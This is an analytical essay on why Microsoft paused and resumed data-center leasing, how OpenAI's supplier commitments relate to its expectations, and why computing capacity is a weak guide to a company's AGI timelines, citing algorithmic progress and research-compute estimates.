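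There is good evidence that Microsoft turned down OpenAI's extra work because it worried about relying on one customer. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and later its right of first refusal, and it was still turning away new AI laboratories in June 2026. 卜 reports in *微软CEO深度访谈* that Nadella again gave the same reason, that such laboratories will sooner or later build their own infrastructure. But Microsoft also accepted OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, so it was limiting its dependence rather than trying to end it. This worry also doesn't explain why Microsoft stopped building for everyone else. It must have expected too little demand from other customers, or thought that sites planned for OpenAI wouldn't suit them.

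The timing of new chips explains some of what happened at the building sites. Crews kept preparing the ground while Microsoft held back the shells and cooling equipment, as a company would if it were waiting for a new design. In Wisconsin, Microsoft mentioned changes in technology. But Oracle and Meta were buying chips from the same supplier and kept building. Old chips also stay useful for longer than Nadella's worry suggests. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found Amazon still renting out a type of Nvidia chip eight years after it first shipped. Cloud companies were removing some working chips to free up power and floor space for newer ones. If space is that scarce, an empty building is valuable whatever chips come next.

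Location explains very little. If Microsoft had wanted to be closer to foreign customers, it should have kept its planned sites abroad. Instead it dropped space in the UK, Japan, India and elsewhere, and TD Cowen found that it was moving some of its international spending to the US. In 2026 it leased a site of about 700 megawatts in Texas, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Microsoft has since built more widely, adding data centers on five continents from July to September 2026. Nadella's point about location doesn't fit the cuts, though it may describe what Microsoft wanted to build later.

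Slow construction can't explain the leasing freeze by itself either, because a slow builder needs landlords more. It also can't explain why Microsoft stopped work on sites that already had power and approvals. But it may have started the chain of events. Oracle broke ground at Abilene in May 2024, and Microsoft stopped signing leases around July. If Microsoft had learned by then that OpenAI's next large site would be somewhere else, it had less reason to lease. The timing fits this explanation, though nobody has published a document that shows the connection.

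Microsoft's greater exposure to loss can explain why it was cautious, but not why it became cautious in mid-2024, because it had just as much to lose in 2023, when it was leasing more than anyone. Nadella's view of AGI has the same limitation as an explanation. Microsoft's exposure does fit the way it resumed expanding. It rented chips from neoclouds instead of owning them, and it got a purchase commitment from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nadella was also willing to rent from SpaceX, if SpaceX had spare capacity.

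Around then, OpenAI was probably starting to take its future work elsewhere, and Microsoft was probably underestimating demand from its other customers. Both could have happened without executives changing their minds about AGI.

### The same question about OpenAI

Like Microsoft's pause, OpenAI's commitments may not be good evidence of what the company expects. A start-up has to raise money, and investors are unlikely to fund a modest plan when competitors have large ones. OpenAI's suppliers may also bear much of the loss if its plan fails.

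A company that can pass some of the risk of idle capacity to its suppliers should sign for more capacity, even if it expects the same demand. Suppose a company would lose as much from an idle gigawatt as from a missing one, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 14 gigawatts. Under the rule for choosing capacity, it should sign for 9 gigawatts. If its suppliers would bear three quarters of the loss from idle capacity, it should sign for 12. In practice suppliers would charge something for taking the risk, which would reduce the difference.

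OpenAI's suppliers, Oracle and CoreWeave, had to think it would probably pay them, but they did not need to expect AGI. A supplier only needs enough revenue to arrive before its own debts fall due. It might also count on finding another tenant if OpenAI leaves, as landlords did after Microsoft dropped its sites.

Events at Abilene in 2026 give reason for caution about inferring a firm's expectations from what it builds. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the end of the companies' planned expansion to long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered leasing the site, with help from Nvidia. Microsoft then took it, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will have 672 megawatts of power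 for its equipment by late 2027, at a cost of $25.5 billion.

One explanation for the two firms' positions by March 2026 is that Microsoft could pay for the site and was short of capacity, while OpenAI and Oracle were having trouble with the financing. This is simpler than treating capacity as a measure of belief and concluding that OpenAI had lost some of its faith in AGI while Microsoft had gained it. Oracle disputed reports of delays at Abilene, so financing may not have been the only reason, but OpenAI's changing needs don't imply a new opinion about AGI either.

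OpenAI's executives probably expect very fast growth, given how much the company has committed to spend. It owes Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year from 2027, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If growth is slower, the executives could lose the company even if suppliers absorb much of the loss. An executive who expected AI to take 20 or 25 years to change the economy would be reluctant to sign that contract.

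OpenAI's contracts are better evidence that it expects to sell a great deal of AI than that it expects AGI by a particular year. ChatGPT and coding assistants could bring in $60 billion a year while people still did most intellectual work. OpenAI could also be right about AGI and still fail to pay Oracle, for example if competitors sold equally good models at lower prices.

### Why computing power is a poor guide to timelines

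Even if a company chose its data-center capacity entirely according to its beliefs about AI, it would be hard to infer from that capacity when the company expects AGI. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. A company that expects a lot of algorithmic progress could expect AGI soon without planning enormous data centers for training.

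For example, suppose two executives both expect AGI in four years. One thinks better methods will halve the computing power required for it every year, and the other thinks they will cut it to a quarter every year. The first therefore expects AGI to need a sixteenth of the computing power it would take today, and the second expects it to need only 1/256. The first executive should plan for 16 times as much computing power as the second, even though they agree on the date.

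The models Anthropic has released also needed less computing power to train than outsiders had assumed. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's new site at Abilene to have the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the site could do 10^26 operations in about two days if it ran at 40 percent of its theoretical speed.

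A single run across that many chips would probably be less efficient, but even if it took a week, that would be a small part of the site's working life. Most of a fleet this large must be for other things, mainly serving customers and running experiments. Its size is therefore better evidence of how many customers the company expects than of how much computing power it thinks AGI will take.

Computing power is still important if Kaplan is right, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its researchers more computing power as AI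 made them more productive. Accounting for the extra computing power brings AI's share below half.

Tadepalli uses a simple formula, in which research labor can come from people or AI:

*speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45*

According to this formula, a laboratory that gets ten times as much computing power but no more labor makes progress about 2.8 times as fast. A company that thought AGI was close and wanted to build it first would therefore have a strong reason to increase its research computing. The exact exponents are uncertain, but it is reasonable to think that more computing power speeds up research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

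The amount of computing a company uses for research would be more informative than its total capacity, but companies rarely publish it. In November 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Microsoft to increase its computing budget for its own models to nearly $16 billion a year within a few years. That is about a tenth of the company's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. If Microsoft's executives became convinced that AGI was near and doubled that budget, without building more for customers, the company would spend nearly $16 billion more a year. Microsoft expected higher component prices to add more than that, $25 billion, to its spending in 2026.
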